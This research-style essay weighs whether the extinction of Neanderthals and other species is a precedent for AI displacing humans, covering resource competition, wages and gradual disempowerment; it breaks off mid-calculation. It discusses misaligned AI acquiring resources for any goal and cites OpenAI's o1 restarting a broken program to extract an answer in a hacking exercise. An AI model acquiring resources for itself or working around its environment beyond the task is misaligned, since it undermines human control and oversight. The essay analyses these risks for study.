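The weak point is the evidence about population size. Archaeologists dispute the estimate that the first modern humans in southwestern France were ten times as numerous as the last Neanderthals. Villa and Roebroeks cite a finding that mitochondrial DNA was 1.5 times as diverse in eight prehistoric modern humans from Europe as in five Neanderthals. But those eight range from a man who lived at Kostenki in Russia about 38,000 years ago to Ötzi, who lived in the Copper Age, so they are a poor guide to how many modern humans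 the last Neanderthals met. The explanations could also overlap, since modern humans might have built larger networks partly because they were innately more sociable.

Europe's first farmers show that one population can displace another without being innately more intelligent. Villa and Roebroeks note that nobody explains the spread of farming by claiming that hunter-gatherers were less intelligent. The farmers had crops and animals that fed more people on the same land. Some hunter-gatherers in central Europe took up farming, while those in southern Scandinavia kept their way of life for about 1,500 years after farming arrived nearby.

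If modern humans prevailed because more of them shared what they knew, the Neanderthals were perhaps just as clever but lost to a population that was collectively more capable. They would then not be an example of a less intelligent species losing to a more intelligent one, which matters for any argument about AI that refers to "more intelligent" populations. The specialists in the survey also leaned towards this explanation, since they rated social advantages above cognitive ones.

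That reading fits Ngo's version of the argument, which emphasised coordination and technology, better than Bostrom's, which emphasised brains. It also broadens the warning in one respect, because AIs with a large enough collective advantage might displace people without being individually more intelligent. But someone who believes only that each AI will outthink each person can't cite the Neanderthals as a precedent.

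### When modern humans did not prevail

Modern humans had much less success against Neanderthals before about 50,000 years ago, though a decisive innate advantage should have let them win whenever the two met.

Modern humans lived in the Levant between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago. At the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel, they buried their dead and used pigments and ornaments. Yet Villa and Roebroeks report that all known human fossils from the region between 80,000 and 47,000 years ago were Neanderthal. A modern human skull from Manot Cave in Israel, described a year after their review, is about 55,000 years old, which shortens the gap in the region's modern human fossil record to about 25,000 years.

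Neanderthals may have driven the modern humans out, or moved in after a change of climate had done so. Archaeologists may have missed modern humans who stayed, because both populations made similar tools and can be distinguished only by their bones. Greenbaum and colleagues proposed that disease could have kept either side from advancing. In any case, the people of Skhul and Qafzeh had symbolic objects and modern anatomy, but these were not enough for them to replace the Neanderthals.

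An even earlier attempt may have reached Greece. *Mapping Interactions of Homo neanderthalensis and Homo sapiens* accepts a skull from Apidima Cave as evidence that modern humans were in Europe more than 200,000 years ago. A second skull from the cave, about 170,000 years old, looks like a Neanderthal's. If both identifications are right, modern humans were there first and Neanderthals came later. But only the back of the older skull survives, and other researchers doubt that it belonged to a modern human. Genetic evidence that the two lineages had already interbred by then makes an early migration plausible, but doesn't show that it reached Greece.

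Even some of the modern humans who met the last Neanderthals left few or no descendants. The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň have no known living descendants, and the man from Peștera cu Oase in Romania belonged to a population that contributed little or nothing to later Europeans. Other modern humans eventually replaced them. The earlier populations may have been too small to survive. Sümer and colleagues found that a woman from Zlatý kůň was a distant relative of people at Ranis, more than 200 kilometres away, which is likely only if the whole population was small.

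Modern humans disappeared from parts of Europe for some of the same reasons that may have affected Neanderthals, and the people who replaced them were of the same species.

### Could the advantage have been innate?

Someone who thinks modern humans were innately superior can reply that the crucial change came late. The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued that a mutation affecting the brain enabled the final expansion out of Africa. Some fossil skulls fit a more gradual change. The earliest modern humans had large brains but longer braincases than ours, and a 2018 study found that the rounder shape typical of living people developed only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The people of Skhul and Qafzeh may therefore have lacked something that later modern humans had.

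The known genetic changes don't fit a sudden late breakthrough very well. The modern version of *NOVA1* is present in all but six of the 650,058 human sequences that Tajima and colleagues checked. They infer that it became common before the ancestors of today's populations separated. Some of those ancestors separated much earlier than 50,000 years ago, so this change probably came long before modern humans replaced the Neanderthals.

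Its estimated benefit is also small. Tajima and colleagues calculate that natural selection favoured the variant by about 0.08 percent per generation. If modern humans had no other advantage and started out equal in number to Neanderthals, they would have taken well over 100,000 years to become a thousand times as numerous. But many such variants could add up to a larger advantage, and a gene that improved communication might help a group more than it helped any one person.

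An innate difference could also have existed long before it mattered. People who lived 50,000 years ago could probably have learned to read, but the ability was useless until someone invented writing. Similarly, modern humans might have been slightly better at learning from strangers but gained little from it until they met enough of them. The late timing therefore doesn't rule out an innate advantage, but it suggests that something else had to change before modern humans could replace the Neanderthals, such as the size of their population, the connections between groups or the knowledge they had accumulated.

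## How often does a more capable population eliminate a weaker one?

Estimating how often a weaker population dies out after meeting a more capable one requires counting cases besides the Neanderthals, including those where both populations survived. The other hominins are the closest comparison. All of them have disappeared, but for most, nobody knows whether modern humans were nearby when the last ones died, so their extinctions support the default claim less strongly than they seem to.

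### What happened to the other hominins?

*Homo erectus* probably died out without our involvement. Its last known population lived on Java about 112,000 years ago, and *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020) puts the arrival of modern humans in the region at about 60,000 years ago. *Homo erectus* surely outlived its youngest known fossils, but to meet modern humans it would have had to survive another 50,000 years without leaving any fossils that we have found. That is about ten times as long as Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe.

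*Homo floresiensis* is now a possible case of rapid replacement, because revised dates put its disappearance from Flores at 60,000 to 50,000 years ago. Researchers used to think that it survived there until about 10,000 years ago, a date that *Hominin interbreeding and the evolution of human variation* repeats. Under the older date, it would have lived in the same part of the world as modern humans for more than 30,000 years, making it a good example of a weaker population surviving beside a stronger one.

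Drought may have been the cause instead. A team from Australia and Indonesia studied stalagmites from a cave a few hundred metres from Liang Bua, the cave where the species was discovered. The chemistry of each layer records how much rain fell in summer and winter. According to the University of Wollongong's *Severe drought linked to the decline of the hobbits 61,000 years ago* (2025), the climate began to dry about 76,000 years ago, and between 61,000 and 55,000 years ago summer rainfall was about half today's level. Remains of *Stegodon*, a small relative of the elephant, become much rarer at Liang Bua from about 61,000 years ago. The team thinks the hominins left the cave in search of water and food, and may then have met modern humans elsewhere on the island.

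The timing fits, but drought is less convincing as a full explanation. Hominins had already lived on Flores for at least a million years, according to *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis*, so they had presumably survived other dry periods. The university also calls *Stegodon* one of their main prey animals, but *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities* examined tooth marks and cut marks on the bones and concluded that Komodo dragons usually ate first, leaving *Homo floresiensis* to scavenge the poorer parts. Losing *Stegodon* would have mattered less to a scavenger with other sources of food.

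A volcanic eruption may also have helped drive *Homo floresiensis* extinct. ScienceAlert reports that a layer of ash about 50,000 years old covers the last *Stegodon* bones and stone tools at Liang Bua, and that the first traces of modern humans lie above it. But the species may have left the cave and survived elsewhere. The evidence doesn't yet show whether drought, an eruption or modern humans caused the extinction, and all three could have contributed.

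Even less is known about *Homo luzonensis*, because a few teeth and bones can't show when or why a species disappeared. The drought on Flores may not have reached Luzon. Sulawesi, which lies between the two islands, was very wet for much of the period from 58,000 to 30,000 years ago, according to lake sediments described in *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue*.

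Denisovans certainly met modern humans, since the two interbred. *The archaeology of climate change* notes that Denisovans and Neanderthals disappeared at about the time of an abrupt cold phase 47,000 years ago, but offers this only as a correlation. The dates don't match well, because Neanderthals survived in Europe for several thousand years after the cold phase, and Denisovans may have done so in Asia. There are too few Denisovan fossils to tell whether the population shrank before or after modern humans arrived.

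Of the five other kinds of hominin, then, modern humans definitely met only two.

### Was climate the common cause?

Raia and colleagues studied six species of *Homo*, the genus that includes modern humans, Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*. They combined 2,754 age estimates from 759 fossil localities with a simulation of past temperature, rainfall and plant growth. They divided each species' history into periods and calculated how much of its full range of climates the species still occupied in each period. A score of 1 means it occupied the whole range, and a score near 0 means it occupied very little.

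The score fell sharply in the last period of three species: *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an older species that may have been the ancestor of both Neanderthals and modern humans. It didn't fall for modern humans, or for two early African species that probably evolved into later ones instead of dying out. Raia and colleagues concluded that climate change was the main factor in *Homo* extinctions, and that competition with modern humans probably added to the Neanderthals' risk.

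A species can also end up in fewer climates because it is dying out for some other reason, such as losing its best land to a rival. To test for this, the researchers drew a polygon around all the sites from each period and measured its area. The area wasn't unusually small in the last period of the Neanderthals or *Homo heidelbergensis*. But a polygon around a few distant refuges also includes the empty land between them. If the last Neanderthals had lived only in Spain, Italy and the Caucasus, the polygon would still have stretched across southern Europe.

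A second test avoids much of this problem. The researchers used the climates each species had lived in before its last period to estimate how badly the next change in climate would have affected it. All three extinct species were more vulnerable than modern humans. But the Neanderthals were the least vulnerable of the three, and their final climates were not unusual for them.

The case for climate is therefore strongest where there was no obvious human rival. The youngest *Homo heidelbergensis* sites that Raia and colleagues list in Europe and Asia are at least 50,000 years older than the first modern humans outside Africa. They left out the Denisovans and the two small island species because their fossil records were too limited. Their findings give good reason to think that hominins sometimes died out without modern humans playing a part, but can't show that climate explains every case.

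### Competition across the hominin family tree

Ecologists often find that new species appear more slowly when many similar species already exist, because the niches are full. They also expect more extinctions then, because more species are competing. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) tests for this pattern in hominins. Van Holstein and Foley used 385 fossil finds to estimate when each species appeared and disappeared, then checked whether the rates of appearance and extinction rose or fell with the number of hominin species alive. They ran the analysis on the published dates of the first and last fossils, and on two sets of dates they had adjusted for missing fossils.

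Across hominins as a whole, new species seemed to appear more slowly when more species already existed. In each version of the model, between 73 and 82 percent of the estimates showed this slowdown. Extinction was not strongly linked to the number of species.

In the genus *Homo*, new species appeared faster and fewer went extinct when more hominins were alive, the reverse of the expected pattern. The extinction result was the strongest in the study. More than 99 percent of the estimates based on the adjusted dates showed less extinction, compared with 77 percent of those based on the published dates.

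The evidence that competition drove hominins to extinction is indirect, although the University of Cambridge announced that competition had "played a major role in the rise and fall of hominins". If competition regularly killed off species of *Homo*, extinctions should have been more common when there were more competitors, but they were less common. Van Holstein and Foley suggest that a single innovative species may have replaced several others at about the same time. The number of species would then have fallen while the extinction rate was high, producing the pattern they found. *Homo erectus* might have replaced earlier kinds of *Homo* in this way, and modern humans the later ones. But a change in climate could also have killed several species together, and the model didn't compare the two explanations.

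The adjusted dates are a further weakness. They put the disappearance of both the Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* within roughly the past 10,000 years, which is about 30,000 years too late for the Neanderthals and perhaps 100,000 years too late for *Homo erectus*. This crowds the extinctions together and probably makes a burst of replacement look more likely than it was. The study's published dates for *Homo erectus* and *Homo floresiensis* have also been superseded. The result is worth testing again with better dates, but for now it is weak evidence that modern humans eliminated the other hominins.

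### Large mammals and great apes

Modern humans met thousands of other species as they spread, and many of the largest disappeared. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* dates the loss of numerous large mammals worldwide to between about 50,000 and 5,000 years ago. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, uses these losses as evidence that intelligent newcomers can eliminate less intelligent animals.

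The post argues that people were mainly responsible for the extinction of large mammals in the Americas, since these animals had survived many similar changes in climate and then disappeared at about the time people arrived. Extinctions also followed human arrival in Australia and Polynesia. Researchers still disagree about how much climate contributed, partly because they have few direct dates for the last animals. Some large animals disappeared without any people nearby. *Direct dating of Pleistocene stegodon from Timor Island, East Nusa Tenggara* dates a *Stegodon* on Timor to about 130,000 years ago, at least 80,000 years before the first known people on the island.

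Stalagmites can help separate the effects of climate and people, because the same layers record both rainfall and the types of plants growing nearby. If the plants changed while rainfall stayed the same, people become a more likely explanation. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* uses such records to assess whether climate or people drove the changes of the past 4,000 years, considering the wetter and drier parts of the island separately.

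According to the forum post, the lost mammals were mostly direct or indirect competitors of people. That description fits large predators better than mammoths, which people hunted. Hunting can eliminate a slow-breeding animal even if hunters kill only a small share each year. If a herd can grow by at most 4 percent a year and hunters kill 5 percent, it shrinks by about 1 percent a year and falls from 10,000 animals to 100 in about 460 years. Hunters who can live on other food don't decline with the herd, so they can keep killing any animals they still find. The lost mammals therefore show that a capable newcomer can destroy other species, but people eliminated many of them by hunting rather than by competing with them for food.

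Africa lost far fewer large mammals than other continents. The post suggests that African animals survived better because they had evolved alongside people, and offers this as a reason to hope that people can adapt as AI develops. But African animals had millions of years to adapt to hominins, much longer than people are likely to have to adapt to AI.

The great apes are a more important exception. Seven species survive apart from our own: chimpanzees, bonobos, two species of gorilla and three of orangutan. All are endangered, and people could eliminate any of them by clearing enough forest. Their survival counts against the idea that the size of the gap in ability decides the outcome, because the Neanderthals died out despite being far closer to us in ability than chimpanzees are.

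Niche overlap explains this better. Neanderthals depended on much the same food as modern humans. Apes live mainly on fruit and leaves in tropical forests, and they ate little of what human hunters wanted. They came under much greater pressure once people wanted the forest itself for farms, timber and mines. Laws and reserves now protect some of them, so their future depends on whether people continue to value them. All seven count as survivors if we consider only extinction, even though none of them is safe from disempowerment.

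### Is elimination the exception?

An essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum argues, by analogy with other animals, that even a powerful, misaligned AI would probably leave people alive. The essayist claims that mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference are far more common between unequal populations than catastrophe.

People and bees benefit each other. People could eradicate bees, but want them to pollinate crops. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves catch rodents, so the wolves gain more by leaving the young monkeys alone.

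The essay uses jellyfish as an example of avoidance, since swimming somewhere else is easier than wiping them out. It adds that rival gangs and companies usually look for new markets instead of fighting until only one remains. Destroying an opponent gets harder as the survivors grow desperate and fight back, so even a much stronger group may prefer to share or stay away.

The essayist's example of indifference is plankton, which people rarely think about. The essayist thinks plankton may be the best comparison for people living alongside a vastly superior AI, but concedes that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species that lived where people wanted to farm or build.

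These examples show that a large difference in power doesn't always lead to extermination. But in most of them, the two sides don't compete for a resource whose shortage limits their population growth. Bees, jellyfish and plankton take almost nothing that people are short of. Geladas graze on grass while the wolves hunt rodents. In the standard equations for competition, a species whose niche doesn't overlap with its neighbour's survives however powerful the neighbour becomes. These cases therefore can't show what happens when both sides need the same land or food.

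Gangs and companies do compete, but they are usually much closer in strength than people and jellyfish. Companies also often drive one another out of business. When a weaker species has wanted what people wanted, it has often fared worse. For example, people exterminated Britain's wolves, which had preyed on their livestock.

The essayist also argues that greater ability wouldn't make catastrophe more likely. A more capable AI could destroy people more easily, but it could also avoid them or cooperate with them more easily. Better communication could create new opportunities to cooperate. For instance, people might pay ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job and agree on a price.

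This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that the power to destroy creates a wish to destroy. It works less well for accidental harm. A small band of farmers who don't care about a forest may clear a few hectares, while an industrial society that cares just as little can clear the whole forest. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) notes that human activity is dramatically increasing extinction rates for many species. Catastrophe became more common for other species as people became more capable.

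People also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. The essayist imagines that an AI might "farm" people for some future benefit, and suggests that they could flourish like well-fed domestic cats. Someone who cares mainly about human control of the future would call that a disaster.

### Turning the cases into a probability

None of these comparisons comes with a published probability for AI. The essayist hesitates to give one, and the post about large mammals doesn't include one. A simple calculation shows why any such number would be fragile.

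Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of an event from a few past cases. If the event happened in *s* of *n* cases, and every underlying rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimated chance for the next case is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here are the results for several possible reference classes:

| Reference class | Cases | Disappeared | Estimated chance for the next case |
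|---|---|---|---|
| Other hominins of the past 120,000 years | 5 | 5 | 86% |
| Hominins that modern humans certainly met | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Living great apes other than humans | 7 | 0 | 11% |
| The five hominins and seven apes together | 12 | 5 | 43% |
| The same 12, plus 1,000 surviving species of plankton | 1,012 | 5 | 0.6% |

None of these numbers is a sensible estimate of the risk from AI. The first class includes *Homo erectus*, which modern humans probably never met. The third includes only living apes, so it couldn't have contained an extinct one. The last includes species that have little to do with us, and an essayist could make catastrophe look as rare as desired by adding more of them. A better class would include every population that depended on the same limiting resource as a more capable newcomer, whether or not it survived. Nobody has compiled such a list for the hominins,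 and the evidence on diet and contact is too poor to do so for most of them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put an upper limit on the yearly probability of human extinction, but only from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the risk is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. A risk of 1 in 14,000 a year would have given them only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. A less strict standard lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000.

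The choice of class matters here too. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the 2 million years for which they say the genus *Homo* has existed, the limit fell to 1 in 870,000. But the genus survived only in the sense that at least one of its species did. The Neanderthals belonged to it and still died out. The researchers also stress that their limits don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, so the limits can't be used as reassurance about AI.

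### What the last survivor sees

Whichever hominin survived longest would have found all its relatives gone, whatever had killed them. Suppose ten valleys each hold two equally capable populations, and bad luck eliminates one population in each valley. If the survivors take their survival as proof of superior ability, all ten groups will conclude that the more capable population won, although ability made no difference. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need evidence of ability that doesn't depend on who survived.

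One commenter on the post about large mammals called us "the last bipedal hominid standing", said we had outcompeted every other large-brained ape since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago, and warned that we could share the fate of *Paranthropus* (a group of hominins with massive jaws) and *Homo habilis* (an early member of our genus) if AI becomes "ecologically competitive with us". But the published dates used by van Holstein and Foley have both disappearing at least a million years ago, long before modern humans existed. Our ancestors may have contributed to their extinction, but any surviving lineage has extinct cousins, as living elephants have mammoths and *Stegodon*. Outlasting them doesn't prove that the survivor eliminated them.

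Survivorship can also distort estimates of the danger to our own species, because people can study their past only if their ancestors survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by assuming that a species has to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before it can investigate its own history. When that stage could arrive by chance at any time, correcting for survivorship changed their limits by less than a factor of two. If natural extinction were very likely, the few species that reached science would usually have done so quickly and would have a short past, but ours is long. The correction fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because then every species with scientists would have a long past, however dangerous its world. The researchers consider such a fixed development time implausible.

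The extinction of our relatives is different, because archaeologists could be having much the same debate today if Neanderthals still lived in Spain. The loss of all five other kinds of hominin is therefore evidence that something made extinction likely. Van Holstein and Foley cite an average lifespan of about a million years for a mammal species. At that rate, a species would have about an 11 percent chance of disappearing within 120,000 years. The chance of five species all disappearing in that time would be about 1 in 54,000 if their extinctions were independent.

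That figure overstates how unlikely the coincidence is. Small island populations are more vulnerable than most mammals, a change in climate can affect several species at once, and choosing the period after seeing the losses makes them look more surprising. Even so, ordinary bad luck is a poor explanation for all five. The calculation doesn't favour modern humans over climate as the cause, but better dates for the last Denisovans, the last hominins of Flores and Luzon, and the first modern humans nearby would help decide between the two explanations.

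## Would advanced AI compete with people for the resources they need?

In the equations for competition, a population dies out when it shares enough of its limiting resources with a rival that can sustain much larger numbers on them. Computers need land, water and energy, which people need to produce food, so AI could compete with us for resources even though it doesn't eat, breathe or raise children.

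### Where the needs overlap

| Resource | What people need it for | What AI would need it for | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Heating, transport, farming, industry | Running and cooling computers, powering robots | High |
| Land and sunlight | Food and housing | Solar power, data centres, factories | High on good land, low in deserts and in space |
| Fresh water | Drinking and irrigation | Cooling | Partial, since other cooling methods exist |
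| Metals and minerals | Buildings and machines | Chips, robots, power stations | High |
| Paid work | Income to buy everything else | Income for the AI's owners, or for the AI itself | Rises as AI can do more jobs |
| Food and oxygen | Survival | Nothing | None directly |

AI could compete with people for farmland even though it doesn't need food. A hectare of wheat that yields four tonnes a year has enough calories to feed about 15 people, which is equivalent to about 1.8 kilowatts of continuous power. A solar farm on the same hectare in a sunny region would average about 100 kilowatts. If an AI's owner could turn that electricity into something valuable, the owner could outbid the farmer for the land.

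Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece, expresses the hope that machines will mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to us. It points out that bacteria survived after animals and plants evolved, because new ways of living don't always abolish old ones. Such an outcome is possible, but bacteria kept many niches that larger organisms couldn't take over. AIs would also start out on Earth, where the existing mines, power stations and chip factories are.

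### What data centres use today

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, for ordinary computing as well as AI. This is less than 2 percent of the world's total. It is an average of 55 gigawatts, about a fifteenth of the energy that the world's people get from food. The local effects can be much larger, because a data centre draws a lot of power in one place, and some grids can't supply new data centres as fast as developers want.

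People direct AI's demand for resources. Companies build data centres because they expect customers to pay for computing, and would close them if the customers left. When a nearby data centre raises a household's electricity bill, the household is competing for power with other people who use computers, much as it might compete with an aluminium smelter. To become a rival population, AIs would have to obtain resources to pursue their own goals and use them to expand. No population of AIs supports itself this way today.

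Any competition from AI for resources may be hard to notice at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with independent AIs. Such teams could win work because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well than work people do without AI. Scientific American expects similar hybrids, such as a company owned by a person, with machines running its operations and research. It warns that an AI with no desire to dominate could still serve an owner who wants to.

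### Why would AIs keep acquiring resources?

Many different goals would give an AI a reason to acquire resources. An AI trying to prove theorems, cure diseases or make paperclips would do better with more computers, and therefore with more electricity, land and metal. It could want these without disliking people or valuing resources for their own sake. A misaligned AI could therefore end up competing with us for resources whatever its goal, as long as having more would help it.

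An AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as keeping a greenhouse at 20 °C, gains little from a second power station. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known writers on AI risk, argued in 2024 that we can't count on AIs to have such limited goals. He argued that a company that built one would go on to build a more ambitious and profitable AI. Even an AI designed to minimize its own effort might build a more ambitious one, if that were the easiest way to get its work done.

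Yudkowsky's example of persistence was a hacking exercise for OpenAI's o1 model. The program that the model had to break into failed to start, so the model found a way to start it and made it output the answer. This shows an AI working around an obstacle in an assigned task, which is very different from gathering resources for itself.

An AI population could also grow faster than a human one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a human expert needs years of training and can't be copied, whereas a trained AI can run on as many computers as its owner can provide. Even a human population growing by 3 percent a year, which is very fast, takes about 23 years to double, but the number of AIs can double as soon as the hardware does.

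By a very rough measure, the world's computers still have far less total capacity than its human brains. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and had reached about 10²¹ operations per second by 2023. It puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the world's computers in 2023 matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If capacity doubled every 2.7 years, as it did between 1980 and 2007, it would take 44 to 62 years from 2023 to match 8 billion brains. If it doubled twice as fast, it would take 22 to 31 years.

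In the equations, faster growth affects how quickly one population replaces another, but not which one wins. Copying could still affect the outcome, because more AIs could build more power stations and chip factories and so raise their own carrying capacity, as the growing human populations did through innovation in Gilpin and colleagues' model.

### Would trade keep people employed?

People might keep their jobs even if AI were better than them at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. You have a comparative advantage in a task if you give up less by doing it than someone else would.

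Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024; republished 2026). Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of engineering, using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value. It makes more sense for the human to see the patient while the AI does the engineering.

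Smith argues that this remains true however abundant AI becomes, as long as something limits the supply of AI without limiting people. Computing power could be such a limit. He cites Rock's law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that turning energy into computing power will stay difficult.

But comparative advantage says nothing about how well the work pays, as *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out. It also takes for granted that the worker is alive to do it. Suppose the human doctor earns the full $200 an hour, and that the land and energy that support her could instead run some AI engineering. Ignoring the cost of the computers, the AI's owner could afford to pay these amounts for them:

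| Share of the AI engineer that her resources could run | Most the AI's owner could pay per hour | Could the doctor outbid the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | Yes |
| 10% | $200 | They could pay the same |
| 50% | $1,000 | No |
| 100% | $2,000 | No |

Above 10 percent, the doctor can't afford the resources that keep her alive, even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine and both sides still gain from every appointment. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* concludes more generally that if an AI needs fewer physical resources than a person to do the same work, it makes more economic sense to use those resources for more AI.

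In Noahpinion, Smith accepts that advanced AI could compete with people for the resources they need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived, because people had better uses for urban land and for the time they had spent looking after horses. He expects governments to limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before the same happens to people. He admits, though, that markets have deprived local people of essentials before. Growing crops for sale may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. India's government then answered to Britain rather than to Indians, so Smith's reassurance depends on people keeping political power.

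Matthew Barnett argued in the debate over the Neanderthals that AIs would usually gain more from trade than from conquest. Peaceful trade can still leave people unable to live on what they earn, though. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what people need to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100 years.

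Barnett's model treats AIs as additional workers. Total output is

*A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is the extra output from one more worker. For example, let *a* be 0.6, *b* be 0.3 and *c* be 0.1. If AIs increase the workforce a hundredfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84 percent (100^−0.4 = 0.16). If capital also increases a hundredfold, they fall by 37 percent (100^−0.1 = 0.63), and an improvement in technology of about 60 percent would make up for the whole loss.

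With these numbers, scarce land alone pushes wages down slowly, so whether wages fall depends on how fast technology improves. Barnett agrees that better technology could keep wages high for many years, but he expects them to fall eventually because technology will reach physical limits while land and energy remain scarce. In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers die and the survivors can demand more. If AIs can replace the workers, the survivors can't demand more, so wages can stay that low.

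Restrepo, who advises the AI company Anthropic on economics, is more optimistic. In his model, average wages stay at least as high as they were before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce now, so in efficient markets they must earn at least that much elsewhere. The guarantee fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo thinks any loss would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

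Even in Restrepo's best case, nobody can earn more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. Wages therefore no longer grow with the economy, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

People could survive even if wages fell. Many pensioners already live without a wage, and other people could live on income from shares in AI companies or on payments from the state. Their survival would then depend on whether governments and property laws kept protecting people whose work nobody needed.

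### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this protection could fail without any AI seizing power. They call the process gradual disempowerment, and their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
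3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another. For example, companies can use their wealth to influence laws, which can then make them wealthier.
6. People may finally be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

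The economy illustrates the second and third steps. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. Most production therefore relies on people as both workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, fewer people would have wages to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what people need.

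A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one whose AI made decisions faster. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make companies depend on AI sooner. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, predicts that companies will freeze hiring while they wait for next year's better AI.

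Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to that in "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. Rulers also have to consider that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated army would remove that possibility, along with much of the threat of revolution.

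People could lose influence while becoming richer. Their share of the economy would shrink, but they might still have plenty to live on. In a worse outcome, AIs would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people couldn't afford necessities such as food. This could happen even while the economy as a whole boomed and entertainment became almost free.

Gradual disempowerment is the closest parallel to competitive exclusion without war. The Neanderthals in the reindeer example went hungry because their neighbours thinned the herds, and nobody had to attack them. In the AI scenario, companies and governments hand over more work to AI because their rivals do, and the resources that support people slowly go to other uses. But modern humans didn't need the Neanderthals' help to expand, whereas AI would at first depend on people to build it, power it and give it authority.

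The argument describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how likely it is or how quickly it would work. Oil states are only a partial test of it. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and has remained a democracy, but most Norwegians also work and pay taxes. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, puts the chance of extinction through this kind of gradual handover at 50 percent, but that is a personal judgement.

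### Could people stop the process?

Governments regulate markets, and voters can remove governments, so one system might correct a failure in another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. A remedy can also move the problem from one system to another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes.

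*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that discusses letting AIs operate through companies with human owners, considers politics the right defence against many kinds of disempowerment. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Neanderthals had no comparable power to limit the number of modern humans. But if officials relied on AI to draft and enforce the laws, and the government no longer needed its citizens' cooperation, winning an election might change less than it does now.

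Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and resist, and that the conflict could slow or reverse AI's spread. Because people respond to what they believe about a situation, fear of AI could change society before AI itself does, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to. But Jedlička also thinks the reaction could cause some of the worst disruption.

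His criticism is fair in that Kulveit and colleagues don't model how strong the resistance would be. But they do consider it, and they suggest measures such as compulsory human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AIs can own, and higher taxes on income from AI. They expect most limits on AI's influence to be temporary fixes, because a country that gave up the economic benefits could fall behind others that didn't. Much therefore depends on whether people act together while companies and governments still need them.

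### Would a spacefaring AI spare the Earth?

Some people expect advanced AI to leave us alone because space has so much more energy and material than the Earth. The Earth's radius *r* is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun *d* is about 150 million kilometres, so the share of the Sun's light that it intercepts is

π*r*²/(4π*d*²) = *r*²/(4*d*²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

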